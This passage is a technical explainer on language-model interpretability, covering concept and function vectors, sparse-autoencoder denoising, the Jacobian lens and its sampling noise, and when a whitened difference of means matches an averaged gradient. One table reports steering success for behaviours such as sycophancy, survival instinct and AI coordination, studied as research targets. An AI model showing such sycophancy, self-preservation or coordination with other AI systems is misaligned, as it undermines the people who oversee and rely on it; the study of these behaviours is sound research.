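3. Replace one head's output with its saved average and measure the rise in the probability of the correct answer, "dirty". This is called activation patching.
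4. Select the few heads with the largest average effect across datasets and add up their outputs.

Opiełka and colleagues also build "concept vectors" by summing the outputs of heads selected in another way. For each head, they compute the cosine between its outputs for every pair of prompts. They then select the heads whose cosines best match whether two prompts show the same relation, regardless of format. The top five heads from this procedure did not overlap with the top five from activation patching in any of the models, although both kinds of head lie in similar layers.

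Function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice questions. In Llama 3.1 70B, the average cosine between vectors from the same question format was 0.90 for function vectors and 0.55 for concept vectors. Neither method subtracts a comparison average, so anything common to a format stays in the vector. If this common part makes up 90% of a function vector's squared length and is perpendicular between formats, vectors for the same relation will have a cosine of at most about 0.1 across formats, even if the relation's own part is identical in both. The near-perpendicular vectors therefore show that format dominates them, but they don't establish that the model has a separate antonym direction for each format. Subtracting the average over all the relations within each format would be a better test of that.

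In the steering experiment, each prompt contained three examples of one relation and then two of English-to-French translation. For the word "salty", the unsteered Llama 3.1 70B gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and 2% to "sweet". The antonym vectors had the following effects:

| Format used to extract the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 points | "sweet" +49 points |
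| French, open-ended | start of a French antonym +31 points | "sweet" +54 points |
| English, multiple-choice | opening bracket +53 points | "sweet" +35 points |

The concept vectors were more consistent across formats, but they had little effect when the prompt contained no examples. Activation patching also did not select their heads, even when the saved outputs came from another format. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that function vectors can start a task, while concept vectors can only strengthen one that the prompt already contains. A direction that stays the same across formats may therefore represent the concept better without driving the behaviour.

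### Filtering with a sparse autoencoder

Another way to deal with unwanted features is to remove them from the activations before averaging. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering* that varied examples add irrelevant features, or noise, to concept vectors, especially for complex concepts such as sycophancy. To remove this noise, they use a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned set (131,072 features for Llama-3.1-8B).

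Zhao and colleagues compute each autoencoder feature's average strength in the positive and the negative examples, keep the k features with the largest absolute differences, and set the rest to zero. They reconstruct the activations from the kept features, add back the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and take the difference of means. They tested six behaviours on 50 open-ended questions each and defined the success rate as the increase in the share of answers that show the desired behaviour.

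| Behaviour | Unfiltered | Filtered, range over four values of k |
|---|---|---|
| AI coordination | 38% | 36–46% |
| Refusal | 34% | 26–32% |
| Sycophancy | 16% | 20–26% |
| Survival instinct | 14% | 18–22% |
| Preference for immediate rewards | 2% | 4–10% |
| Willingness to be corrected | 14% | 10–18% |

With the best k for each behaviour, the average rises from about 20% to 26%. But choosing the best of four results on the test questions exaggerates the gain. Averaged over all four values of k, the gain is about 2 points, or one question in 50. The filter may help with some behaviours, but this experiment is too small to show a general improvement.

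In a counterfactual test, Zhao and colleagues put the discarded features back at increasing strength and rebuilt the vectors. Steering success generally fell, which shows that the discarded features harm steering when amplified. The test is weaker evidence that they harm it at their natural strength, because amplifying them also makes the useful features a smaller share of the vector.

The filter can also remove real signal, because it selects features by the size of the difference between the groups, not their meaning. If the autoencoder had one feature for each part of the honesty example, keeping the top two would remove length and raise the cosine with honesty only from 0.61 to 0.64. Keeping only the top one would remove honesty and leave the full stop. The filter is better suited to removing many small chance differences than a large systematic confound. Filtering cut the success of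 linear probes on AI coordination from 24% to at most 12%, possibly because it removed useful signal.

*Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) instead extracts several basis vectors, which generally score higher than the difference of means on a measure of semantic consistency. But a consistent vector doesn't necessarily represent the intended concept, since a direction that represents only full stops could be just as consistent.

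### What the usual checks can detect

Matched pairs cancel whatever both members share, but not the differences that come with the concept. If dishonest answers to the same questions tend to be longer, the difference of means will still include length. Scherbakov and colleagues generate a shared setting before writing each pair of stories, which controls the language, genre and situation, but a model may still use more dialogue when it writes about deception. Comparing the lengths, final tokens and common words of the two groups can reveal such differences, but only those the researcher thinks to measure.

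Shuffling the labels tests whether the difference of means is larger than chance would produce. It can't detect a confound, because shuffling also breaks the link between the confound and the label. In the honesty example, the shuffled vectors would be close to zero in a large sample, so the real vector would pass easily even though honesty accounts for only 37% of its squared length.

Shuffling the labels can also mislead when researchers rescale the vector. Yuan and Vlachos found that a vector from shuffled labels still switched all the model's answers to "contradiction", while random vectors of the same size had no effect. They attribute this to the confound between success and label. The activations may vary mainly along the axis between the labels, so that even a chance difference points along it, and rescaling brings that small difference to full strength. Researchers should therefore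 compare the lengths of the real and shuffled vectors before rescaling, over many shuffles.

Comparing a vector with those for unrelated concepts can reveal a component that the whole procedure adds, such as one from a shared comparison set or a very large coordinate, but not a confound that affects only one concept. Another check is to steer the model on tasks unrelated to the concept. Yuan and Vlachos point out that trivia questions would miss a bias towards the answer "contradiction", because those questions don't use that label. They recommend tasks that use the same answer labels and that the model already performs well.

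Testing a vector on new formats can reveal a confound only if the confound and the concept no longer occur together in those formats. Scherbakov and colleagues left out one language, genre or story-writing model at a time, and the resulting vectors still almost perfectly separated the stories they had left out. This is strong evidence against a confound specific to one language, genre or model, but the two story-writing models could still share a habit that confounds the vectors. The vectors also found examples of every concept in real conversations or web text, but that test searched for successful cases, so a partly confounded vector could pass it. If a vector fails in a new format, it may be confounded, or the model may represent the concept differently in each format.

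Computing the vector against several comparison sets can show how much it depends on the choice of contrast. Some variation is legitimate, because honesty has more than one opposite, such as lying and evasiveness. Agreement between the vectors doesn't rule out a flaw in the concept examples, such as the suits and ties in the earlier "CEO" pictures. Detecting that flaw would require pictures of CEOs in other clothes.

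## How is an averaged Jacobian computed, and how noisy is it?

An averaged Jacobian requires no examples of the concept, so it avoids the confounds that can distort a difference of means. But it also has sampling noise, and averaging can cancel effects that are large in every context.

### From one prompt to one direction per token

The Jacobian lens that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues describe in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* starts from one activation h, at layer l and position t of a prompt. A small change to h passes through the remaining layers and changes the final activation at position t. Later tokens take in information from earlier ones, so it also changes the final activation at later positions t′. The Jacobian for one pair of positions is

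K(t, t′) = ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t)

Row i of K is the gradient of coordinate i of the final activation, so for a model whose activations have 4,096 coordinates, K is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix.

K depends on the prompt. Gurnee and colleagues argue that it mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the particular use of the concept in that prompt. To isolate the general tendency, they average over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

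Jₗ = average of K(t, t′) over prompts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

The product Jₗh estimates the average effect of h on the final activations. Multiplying it by the unembedding matrix W gives a score for each token, so each row of WJₗ is the direction for one token at layer l. Suppose activations have two coordinates, Jₗ has rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0, 1), and the unembedding row for "spider" is (1, 2). The spider direction is then 1 × (0.5, 0.2) + 2 × (0, 1) = (0.5, 2.2). The score for "spider" at an activation of (2, 1) is the dot product of that activation with the spider direction, which is 3.2.

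The full readout also includes the model's final normalization, which rescales a vector to a standard size:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jₗh))

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) writes out the scores that the softmax turns into probabilities. The normalization divides Jₗh by its size and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain, which becomes part of the token's direction. The size is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect their ranking.

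Researchers can add up one coordinate of the final activations over all positions and take the gradient of that sum, instead of computing K separately for each pair of positions. The unwanted pairs, in which the output comes before the activation, contribute zero because an output cannot depend on later activations.

```
for each prompt:
    run the model and store h[l][t] for all layers and positions
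    for each coordinate i of the target layer:
        S = sum of coordinate i over all target positions
        g[l][t] = gradient of S with respect to h[l][t]
        row i of Jprompt[l] = average of g[l][t] over t
J[l] = average of Jprompt[l] over prompts
directions[l] = W × J[l]        # one row per token
```

One backward pass gives row i of the Jacobian for every layer. GPT-2 medium has 1,024 coordinates, so each prompt takes 1,024 backward passes. *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineering analysis on LessWrong, reports that 100 prompts took 40 minutes on one graphics processor.

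The formula averages over later positions, while the code sums over them. A prompt of 128 tokens has 128 × 129/2 = 8,256 pairs of positions, so the code's result is 8,256/128 = 64.5 times the average over pairs. Normalization removes this factor from the readout, but the factor still changes the length of the token directions, so a steering strength that works with one implementation may be far too large for another. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026), which fits the lens to a different architecture, Mamba, uses the sum in its formula and gives every prompt equal weight.

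### Logit lens, tuned lens and other gradient methods

The logit lens applies the final normalization and the unembedding matrix directly to h. This is the same as setting Jₗ to the identity matrix, and it assumes that every layer represents tokens in the same coordinates. The tuned lens multiplies h by a fitted matrix and adds a fitted constant vector, both trained so that the readout at each layer matches the model's final prediction. The fit can therefore use any cue in the activation that predicts the output, whether or not the model uses that cue.

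Other methods use gradients too, but they differentiate and average different things.

| Method | What it differentiates | What it averages over |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens | Final activations, with respect to an earlier activation | Prompts, source positions and later positions |
| Jacobian for one relation | The representation of an attribute, with respect to that of its subject | A handful of examples of the relation |
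| Prompt-specific linear map | The model's output for one prompt, with some parts held fixed | Nothing |
| Kim and colleagues' sensitivity | One class score, with respect to an activation | Nothing; the TCAV score counts signs |
| Gradient of a concept predictor | A fitted classifier's output, with respect to an activation | Labelled examples |

Hernandez and colleagues developed the method for single relations. Their map for "plays instrument", as Gurnee and colleagues describe it, produces "trumpet" from "Miles Davis". The Jacobian lens extends this approximation from one relation to everything the model may write.

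*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) computes a separate linear map for each prompt instead of averaging over prompts. It treats attention weights, normalization factors and part of each activation function as constants when taking the gradient. The resulting map reproduces the output for that prompt almost exactly but is of little use for other prompts.

For the last method in the table, a researcher trains a nonlinear classifier to predict a concept from activations, then averages the classifier's gradients to find the direction in which the prediction rises fastest on average. Although this direction is a gradient, it resembles a difference of means more than the Jacobian lens, because it depends on labelled examples, inherits their confounds, and contains no information about how the activation affects the model's output.

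### Noise from prompts and positions

The earlier error and cosine formulas also apply to a single average over n prompts, if we treat the matrix as one long vector and each prompt as one example. *Anthropic's J-Lens* measured the error in GPT-2 medium and found that it falls as 1/√n. The error at layer 4 was about four times as large as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts for the same accuracy.

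Positions within a prompt share a topic, a style and much of their context, so their Jacobians are correlated. If every two positions have correlation ρ, then T positions carry as much information as

T / (1 + (T − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With an assumed ρ of 0.1, 128 positions count as 128/13.7, or about 9. Prompts ten times as long would raise this only to 9.9, whereas ten times as many prompts would give ten times as much information. A researcher who bootstraps the lens should therefore resample whole prompts. If she resamples positions, her standard errors will be too small by a factor of about √13.7 = 3.7.

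The Jacobians can also be heavy-tailed, meaning a few are far larger than the rest. Suppose 99 prompts have the same Jacobian, of size 1, and the hundredth has one of size 99 in an unrelated direction. The unusual prompt contributes as much to the average as all the others together, and the cosine between the average and the common Jacobian is only 0.71. A split-half check would reveal this, because only one half contains the unusual prompt, but it can't detect such prompts if they occur once in 10,000 and the sample contains none.

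Gurnee and colleagues considered several remedies:

- leaving out the first few positions, or positions with an unusually large activation
- leaving out prompts with an unusually large Jacobian
- taking the median of each matrix entry over prompts instead of the mean

Large Jacobians aren't necessarily noise, however. In Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, the measure of interest is the energy of a pair of positions, the squared size of its Jacobian. In Qwen3-8B, a small share of the pairs held most of the energy. Yan and colleagues fitted lenses on 200 examples and counted the combinations of layer and position at which the ten highest-ranked tokens included an intended intermediate concept. The average count changed as follows:

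| Pairs of positions used | Average count |
|---|---|
| All | 18.7 |
| Top 50% by energy | 18.6 |
| Top 20% by energy | 22.1 |
| Top 10% by energy | 22.0 |
| Top 1% by energy | 16.5 |
| Same position only (t′ = t) | 17.1 |

The pairs with little energy seem to add more noise than signal. The best fraction was chosen using results on these same tasks, so the gain may be somewhat smaller elsewhere. Recall on multi-step questions didn't improve. In the last row, a lens that ignores every later position recovers nearly as many concepts as the full one, even though a main reason to use a Jacobian lens is to capture an activation's effect on later text.

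### Effects that cancel

Suppose that a direction raises the score for "yes" by 1 in 60% of contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other 40%. The average effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the variance is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. With one independent measurement per prompt, the estimates and their standard errors are:

- 10 prompts: 0.2 ± 0.31
- 1,000 prompts: 0.2 ± 0.03

With 10 prompts, the estimate has the wrong sign about 17% of the time and is exactly zero another 20%. With 1,000 prompts, it is close to the true average of 0.2, but the effect isn't 0.2 in any single context. A second direction that always raises the score by 0.3 would look stronger in the lens, even though the first direction's effect is more than three times as large in magnitude on every prompt.

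The median doesn't solve this problem. In a large sample it would be +1, the effect in the majority of contexts, regardless of how large the effect is in the rest. Replacing the mean with the median therefore changes what the lens estimates, as well as its sensitivity to outliers.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give an exact formula for how strongly a direction v of length one survives the averaging:

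size of Jₗv = magnitude × lag coherence × context coherence

Magnitude is the average size of the effect for a single pair of positions. Lag coherence is 1 if the effect is the same at every later position, and falls towards 0 if the effect varies from token to token. Context coherence is 1 if the effect is the same in every context. In the example, the magnitude is 1 and the context coherence is 0.2. If the lag coherence were 0.5, the lens would show an effect of 0.1.

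The lens should therefore favour stable properties, such as a document's topic, over properties that change with each word, such as part of speech. Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on artificial sequences whose hidden states they controlled. When they changed the coherence of a state, the lens changed as predicted, both for an ideal statistical predictor and for a small transformer. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how often important effects cancel in a large language model.

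An average Jacobian may not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it. For example, if one context rotates a pair of coordinates by 60° and another rotates them by 60° in the opposite direction, the average halves every vector in that plane without rotating it. In four open models, the largest singular values of the average Jacobian, which measure how strongly it stretches different directions, differed visibly from those of individual Jacobians.

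Two modified lenses are designed to recover effects that cancel. Ostrow and colleagues weight later positions with a wave of a chosen frequency, so effects that alternate at that frequency add up. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and combines the eight matrices with positive or negative weights. This would help in the "yes" example if the two kinds of context fell into different clusters. But each cluster has fewer examples, so its average is noisier.

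### How many prompts, and which recipe?

Gurnee and colleagues tested their choices on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with two measures. The first was how often a prompt's known unspoken concept, such as the spider in the example prompt, appeared among the top-ranked tokens at any layer. The second was how much the model's output changed when they removed the concept's direction from the activations.

They varied the number of 128-token prompts from 1 to 1,000. The lens did better than the logit and tuned lenses with as few as 10 prompts, and more prompts brought only modest improvements. The Jacobian from 10 prompts may still be inaccurate, since a concept with a noisy direction can reach the top of the ranking as long as its score stays above those of the other tokens. An effect with little coherence, like the one in the "yes" example, would need hundreds of prompts.

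The choice of target layer made a small difference. Although the formula refers to the final layer, the default lens stops at the output of the second-to-last layer. Including the last layer sometimes added noisy tokens to the readouts, perhaps because that layer mainly adjusts the prediction of the next token.

Another variant freezes attention by blocking gradients through the attention weights. Changing an activation can affect both which positions the model attends to and what information it moves between them, and this variant counts only the effect on the information moved. Freezing attention could increase the effect of removing a direction, which suggests that the blocked gradients add some noise or cancellation.

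Gurnee and colleagues compared five recipes, each with the mean and with the median, and found fairly similar results. The mean with the second-to-last layer as its target was slightly better at recovering concepts. They also tried other kinds of text, left out the first few tokens, and left out positions where the next token was not a word or a number, but none of these changes meaningfully improved the results. These tests support using the lens to find concepts in one large model, but they are weaker evidence about the exact angle of a direction, because two rather different vectors can rank the same concept first.

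In an image model, changing the target layer altered the directions more than changing the sample of pictures did. *JLD* (2026), which uses a Jacobian lens to measure how similar two pictures look, compared the sets of directions found by different fits on a scale where 1 means identical. Fits from 10 and 100 pictures had an overlap of 0.88, while fits targeting the final output and the next layer had an overlap of 0.51. Fits from each half of the 100 pictures overlapped with the full fit by 0.94 to 0.96, but this is somewhat inflated because the full set includes both halves.

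### Faults that more prompts don't fix

A Jacobian describes the effect of tiny changes, but many parts of a model respond only to large ones. For example, a component might have no effect until spider-related activation passes a threshold, then raise the score for "spider" by 1 for each unit above it. If activations exceed the threshold at 1% of positions in ordinary text, the average slope is 0.01, but in a text about spiders it could be 1. Sampling more ordinary text would only make the estimate of 0.01 more precise.

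Yan and colleagues separate this into two errors. Even the best single linear map cannot reproduce a nonlinear response, and the averaged Jacobian may not be the best linear map. In Qwen3-8B, both errors were larger for layers further from the output, which may be one reason the lens gives poor readouts in early layers.

The order of averaging and normalization also matters. *REVEAL* (2026), which uses the lens to study AI agents, notes that averaging the Jacobians of final activations differs from averaging the derivatives of token scores, because the normalization depends on the context. As a simplified example, suppose a direction changes the final activation by +10 towards "spider" in one context and by −2 in another, and the final activations have sizes 10 and 1, respectively. The average change is +4, but after dividing by size, the changes are +1 and −2, which average −0.5. The lens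 would show the direction as promoting "spider", although it lowers the spider score on average.

The lens also has directions only for single tokens. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "prompt injection", which appears as the separate tokens "prompt" and "injection", so a reader has to notice that they belong together. Other concepts may be spread over many tokens and never rank highly, even if the model represents each with a single direction.

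### Reproductions on open models

Several people have fitted the lens to open models. Four write-ups include detailed checks of the code: *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, *JLence*, *Anthropic's J-Lens*, and a LessWrong post titled *J-Lens*.

| Reproduction | Models | Text used for fitting | Check against a direct calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* | Olmo 3 7B | 25 documents, up to 128 tokens each | Difference of 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
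| *JLence* | Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B, Gemma-2 2B and 9B | Wikipedia and small test sets | Error of 0.5–2.1% |
| *Anthropic's J-Lens* | GPT-2 medium | 100 prompts of 128 tokens, without the first 16 positions | Error below 10⁻⁶ on a toy model |
| *J-Lens* | GPT-2 small and medium | 30 and 150 sequences | Error of 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ |

A computed Jacobian can be checked with a finite difference. The researcher moves an activation a small step in each of two opposite directions, runs the model both times, and compares the change in output with the Jacobian's prediction. The step must be small enough for the response to be nearly linear, but if it is too small, rounding error hides the change. For Gemma-2 9B, *JLence* reports an error of 0.5% with a step of 0.1. The error rose to 7% with a step of 0.01 and 33% with 0.001 because of the check, not the Jacobian.

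Other tests have exact answers. Setting J to the identity matrix must reproduce the logit lens, and it did in both *JLence* and *J-Lens*. At the target layer, an activation affects only itself, so J must be the identity matrix if the code sums over later positions, or the identity matrix multiplied by 2/(T + 1) if it averages over all pairs of T positions.

An error in the code can be hard to distinguish from noise. The code for the Olmo lenses at first recorded the activation entering each layer instead of the one leaving it. This gave the Jacobian of the neighbouring layer, which still had a cosine of 0.96 with a published lens. After the correction, the code reproduced the published lens for Qwen3.5-4B with a cosine of 0.998 over 12 concept tokens.

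*J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training* also measured the sampling noise. Two lenses for the same model, computed from separate sets of 25 documents, had a cosine of 0.987 with each other. By the earlier formula, each would have a cosine of about 0.99 with the lens from unlimited text. This measurement used 32 random directions at layer 20, so estimates for particular concepts or at earlier layers may be noisier.

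Cosines between lenses can also be misleadingly high. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so part of any activation passes straight through to the end, and this part of J is the identity matrix in every model. Because of this shared part, the lenses of a randomly initialized Olmo model and the trained one had a cosine of 0.51. Subtracting the identity reduced it to 0.008. The same subtraction would lower a raw cosine of 0.987 only to about 0.98, because the identity makes up roughly a quarter of the squared length.

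Some lenses are published with too little information to judge their noise. The *jspace-lenses* collection, which includes a lens for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, reports that the running average was changing by about 5% after 40 prompts. If this is the change from adding one prompt, the standard error is about 6 (√39) times as large, because the newest prompt has a weight of only 1/40 in the average. The relative error would then be about 31%, and the cosine with the true average about 0.95.

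A different collection, also called *jspace-lenses*, used 1,000 prompts for Llama-3.1-8B. To save time, it replaced the 4,096 backward passes with 32, each using a random projection (a random mixture of the output coordinates). The estimate is correct on average, but the projections add noise. If every prompt has new projections, the added squared error is at least 4,096/(32 × 1,000), or about 13%, of the squared size of J. That alone limits the cosine with the true average to about 0.94, lower than the cosine for the Olmo estimate from 25 documents.

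Other fits use between 100 and about 600 prompts. *The Jacobian lens*, an online course chapter, fitted Qwen3.5-0.8B on 100 Wikipedia prompts, which took about 11 hours on a laptop. *J-Space* (2026) used a lens for Gemma 3 4B that the interpretability platform Neuronpedia had fitted on 616 Wikipedia passages. On the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has", the lens's top token was "spiders" at layers 22 to 24 of 34. *JLence* tested Gemma-2 9B with a question about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower. "Paris" became the top token at layer 25 with the Jacobian lens, six layers earlier than with the logit lens. *JLence* also found that small samples left the earlier layers noisy and that more Wikipedia text visibly improved them.

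*J-Lens* reports that on GPT-2, the Jacobian lens ranked the model's own next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the cause, because raising the number of sequences from 30 to 150, which should more than halve the noise, hardly changed the result. Leaving out early positions helped more. Averaged over the early layers, the median rank of the correct token improved from 8,320 to 1,937 without the first 16 positions and to 408 without the first 32, though the logit lens was still far better.

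The choice of test is part of the explanation. Gurnee and colleagues designed the Jacobian lens to find unspoken concepts, and they also found that it was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the next token. However, in GPT-2 it also did worse than the logit lens at predicting tokens further ahead, a task where averaging over later positions should help.

*Anthropic's J-Lens* found a more specific fault in the J computed for GPT-2 medium. Its strongest directions had about ten times the gain of the part that passes the input through unchanged, and they favoured punctuation and grammatical words. Adding a multiple of the identity matrix to J improved next-token predictions at every layer. At layer 12, the corrected lens scored 0.294, above the logit lens at 0.275. The correction mixes the two lenses, so it should help on a test where the logit lens is stronger.

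In *J-Lens*, keeping only the largest 1% of the entries of J also appeared to help, as the lens then beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But over 60 test prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all common ones such as commas and spaces. The entries kept belonged mostly to two of the very large coordinates known in GPT-2. These coordinates can therefore distort an averaged Jacobian as well as a difference of means.

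## When should the two estimators point the same way?

Because a difference of means describes the inputs and an averaged gradient describes effects on the output, the cosine similarity between them can be low even when both estimates are accurate. But under certain conditions, whitening the difference of means gives it the same direction as the averaged gradient.

### Why the cosine depends on the units

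The earlier example had a difference of means of (4, 3) and a gradient of (0, 2), with a cosine of 0.6. Suppose we rewrite the model so that it stores the second coordinate at ten times its size and divides it by ten before any later layer uses it. The outputs stay the same, but the difference of means becomes (4, 30) because the groups now differ ten times as much in that coordinate. The gradient becomes (0, 0.2) because each unit now has a tenth of the effect. The cosine rises to 0.99. If the model instead stores the coordinate at a tenth of its size, the vectors become (4, 0.3) and (0, 20), and the cosine falls to 0.07.

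The dot product is 6 in all three versions because the predicted effect of adding the difference of means can't depend on the choice of coordinates. If a matrix A converts old coordinates to new ones, a difference of means d becomes Ad and a gradient b becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀb. A rotation changes both vectors in the same way, so it preserves the cosine. Stretching a coordinate generally changes the cosine because it affects the two vectors differently.

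The choice of units also affects which steering vector looks most efficient. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) points out that a token's direction in the Jacobian lens is the steepest first-order steering direction across contexts, meaning that it has the largest average first-order effect of any vector of the same length. Length depends on the units, so a different change to the activation may be the steepest in other units.

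To avoid this problem when comparing two activation differences, a and b, researchers can compare their predicted effects, Ja and Jb. These effects don't depend on the units at the earlier layer, but their cosine depends on the units at the later layer and on the lens. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* notes that replacing the Jacobian lens with the R-lens, which computes gradients by modified rules, changes how similar two directions appear.

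### Stein's lemma

Let x be an activation that follows a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ. Let g(x) be a differentiable output, such as the probability of "spider", that doesn't grow too fast as x moves away from the mean. ∇g(x) is the gradient of g at x, and E is the average over the distribution of x. Stein's lemma is

E[∇g(x)] = Σ⁻¹ E[g(x)(x − μ)]

The left side is the average gradient. The right side can be computed without derivatives by multiplying each activation's deviation from the mean by the output, averaging the results and whitening the average.

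The proof uses integration by parts. If p(x) is the probability density of x, then

E[∇g(x)] = ∫ ∇g(x) p(x) dx = −∫ g(x) ∇p(x) dx

The boundary term vanishes because g(x)p(x) approaches zero far from the mean. For a Gaussian, ∇p(x) = −Σ⁻¹(x − μ)p(x), and substituting this into the last integral gives the lemma.

To apply this to a concept, let y be 1 for activations with the concept and 0 for the rest. Let π be the share with the concept, and let g(x) be the probability that y = 1 given x. Then E[g(x)(x − μ)] equals E[y(x − μ)], which is π times the concept group's average deviation from μ. The overall mean μ includes the concept group, so this deviation is (1 − π)d, where d is the difference of means. Therefore

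E[∇g(x)] = π(1 − π) Σ⁻¹d

The whitened difference of means points in the same direction as the average gradient, and π(1 − π) affects only its length.

Here Σ is the covariance of all the activations together. Linear discriminant analysis, a standard method for classifying examples, whitens with the covariance within each group instead. The two matrices differ only by a multiple of ddᵀ, which changes the length of the whitened vector but not its direction.

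The same result holds without Stein's lemma if both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance matrix. The probability of the concept then depends on a single weighted sum of the coordinates, so its gradient points along Σ⁻¹d at every activation. The combined distribution isn't Gaussian in this case, so the two derivations rest on different assumptions.

Yan and colleagues apply the lemma to every coordinate of the final activation. For Gaussian activations, the averaged Jacobian then equals the ordinary least-squares matrix for predicting the final activation from an earlier one.

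### Two correlated coordinates

Suppose an activation has two coordinates with the covariance matrix

Σ = [[1, 2.4], [2.4, 9]]

The two coordinates have standard deviations of 1 and 3 and a covariance of 2.4, so their correlation is 2.4/(1 × 3) = 0.8. The output depends only on the first coordinate, so its gradient points along (1, 0). If the high-output group averages 1 higher than the other group in the first coordinate, it averages 2.4 higher in the second, because the coordinates are positively correlated. The difference of means is therefore (1, 2.4), and its cosine with the gradient is 1/√(1 + 2.4²) = 0.38.

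Whitening removes the part due to the correlation:

Σ⁻¹ = (1/3.24) × [[9, −2.4], [−2.4, 1]]

Σ⁻¹(1, 2.4) = (9 − 5.76, −2.4 + 2.4)/3.24 = (1, 0)

The two estimates can therefore agree exactly after whitening even when their raw cosine is low, and with thousands of coordinates the raw cosine can be much lower still. If the lemma holds and the gradient has an equal component along every principal direction of the covariance, the raw cosine is √(k/D), where D is the number of coordinates and k is the effective number of dimensions defined earlier. With k = 41 and D = 4,096, the raw cosine is 0.10, compared with a typical magnitude of about 0.016 for two random directions.

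A version of the cosine that doesn't depend on the units is

b·d / √(bᵀΣb × dᵀΣ⁻¹d)

where b is the average gradient. It reaches 1 only when b points along Σ⁻¹d. In the two-coordinate example it is exactly 1, while the ordinary cosine is 0.38. It is a better test of whether the estimators agree, but it requires a reliable estimate of Σ⁻¹.

The choice of covariance matrix also matters. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) describes an earlier framework by Park and colleagues that uses the covariance of the unembedding rows rather than that of the activations. At the last layer, the difference between two tokens' unembedding rows is the gradient of the difference between their scores. Park and colleagues multiply such differences by the covariance matrix raised to the power −1/2, and activation differences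 by the same matrix raised to the power 1/2. Under their assumptions, the two resulting vectors for a concept coincide. This result agrees with Stein's lemma for every concept only if the covariance of the final activations is proportional to the inverse of the unembedding covariance.

Nguyen and Leng use this second transformation, which they call a whitening map, in their estimator. They divide each pair's activation difference by its length after the transformation, then add up the rescaled differences. This changes how much each pair counts but not the direction of its difference. If every difference pointed along (1, 2.4), their estimate would too, so their method doesn't recover the gradient the way multiplying by Σ⁻¹ does.

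### Patterns and filters

In the two-coordinate example, (1, 2.4) is a pattern and (1, 0) is a filter. A pattern describes how activations change as a signal gets stronger. A filter is a set of weights for measuring the signal, and it can have zero weight on coordinates that change with the signal or nonzero weight on coordinates that don't.

Suppose one microphone records a voice and a hum, while a second records only the hum. The pattern for the voice is (1, 0), because only the first recording changes when someone speaks. The best filter is (1, −1), because subtracting the second recording removes the hum. The second microphone gets a large weight although it records no voice. Similarly, a large classifier weight on a coordinate doesn't show that the coordinate carries the concept.

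A difference of means estimates a pattern, and the weights of a linear classifier form a filter. A gradient is also a filter, in the sense that its dot product with a change in the activation gives the first-order effect on the output. Wenkmann and Garreau describe pattern-based concept vectors, which Pahde and colleagues introduced to reduce sensitivity to noise. The method estimates the direction that best correlates with a concept's intensity, rather than the best boundary between two groups. For a concept that is either present or absent, regressing each coordinate on the label gives exactly the difference of means.

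The distinction also matters for steering. In the two-coordinate example, adding either (1, 0) or (1, 2.4) raises the first coordinate by 1, so both have the same effect on the output. The first vector is shorter (length 1 instead of 2.6), but it changes the first coordinate without the usual change in the second. Relative to the natural variation of the activations, measured by √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), adding (1, 0) is a change of 1.67 standard deviations and adding (1, 2.4) is a change of 1. Whenever the lemma holds, the vector that makes the smallest change by this measure for a given first-order effect is a multiple of the difference of means. This may help explain why Marks and Tegmark found that the difference of means steered better than directions from classifiers of similar accuracy.

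### Where the assumptions fail

Ostrow and colleagues object to Yan and colleagues' argument because real activations aren't Gaussian, pointing to the few very large coordinates in transformers. Yan and colleagues themselves derive an exact formula for the gap between the regression matrix and the averaged Jacobian. The gap is the average product of the output's deviation from its mean and the density's departure from a Gaussian. It is zero for any distribution if the output is a linear function of the activation. The lemma therefore fails only when the activations are non-Gaussian and the output is nonlinear, and both are true of language models.

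The error can be large even without extreme values. Suppose the first coordinate is always close to −1 or +1, equally often, and part of the model switches the output from 0 to 1 as this coordinate passes 0. The second coordinate is independent of the first, has a standard deviation of 1, and adds 0.05 to the output per unit. The output hardly responds to small changes near −1 or +1, so the average gradient is about (0, 0.05). The right side of the lemma is (0.5, 0.05), and its cosine with the average gradient is only 0.10. The difference of means therefore captures the effect of the first coordinate, which is almost absent from the average gradient.

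A model's output also depends on activations at other positions. Suppose the output is the sum of an activation's first coordinate and a number stored at an earlier token. The later layers read that number directly from the earlier token. The activation's second coordinate holds a copy of the number, which the later layers do not use. The gradient with respect to this activation is (1, 0), but the output also rises one for one with the copy, so a regression gives (1, 1). The cosine between the two directions is 0.71. Whitening corrects for correlations between the coordinates of one activation, but not for correlations with information elsewhere in the prompt. An intervention that changed only the copy would show that it has no effect on the output.

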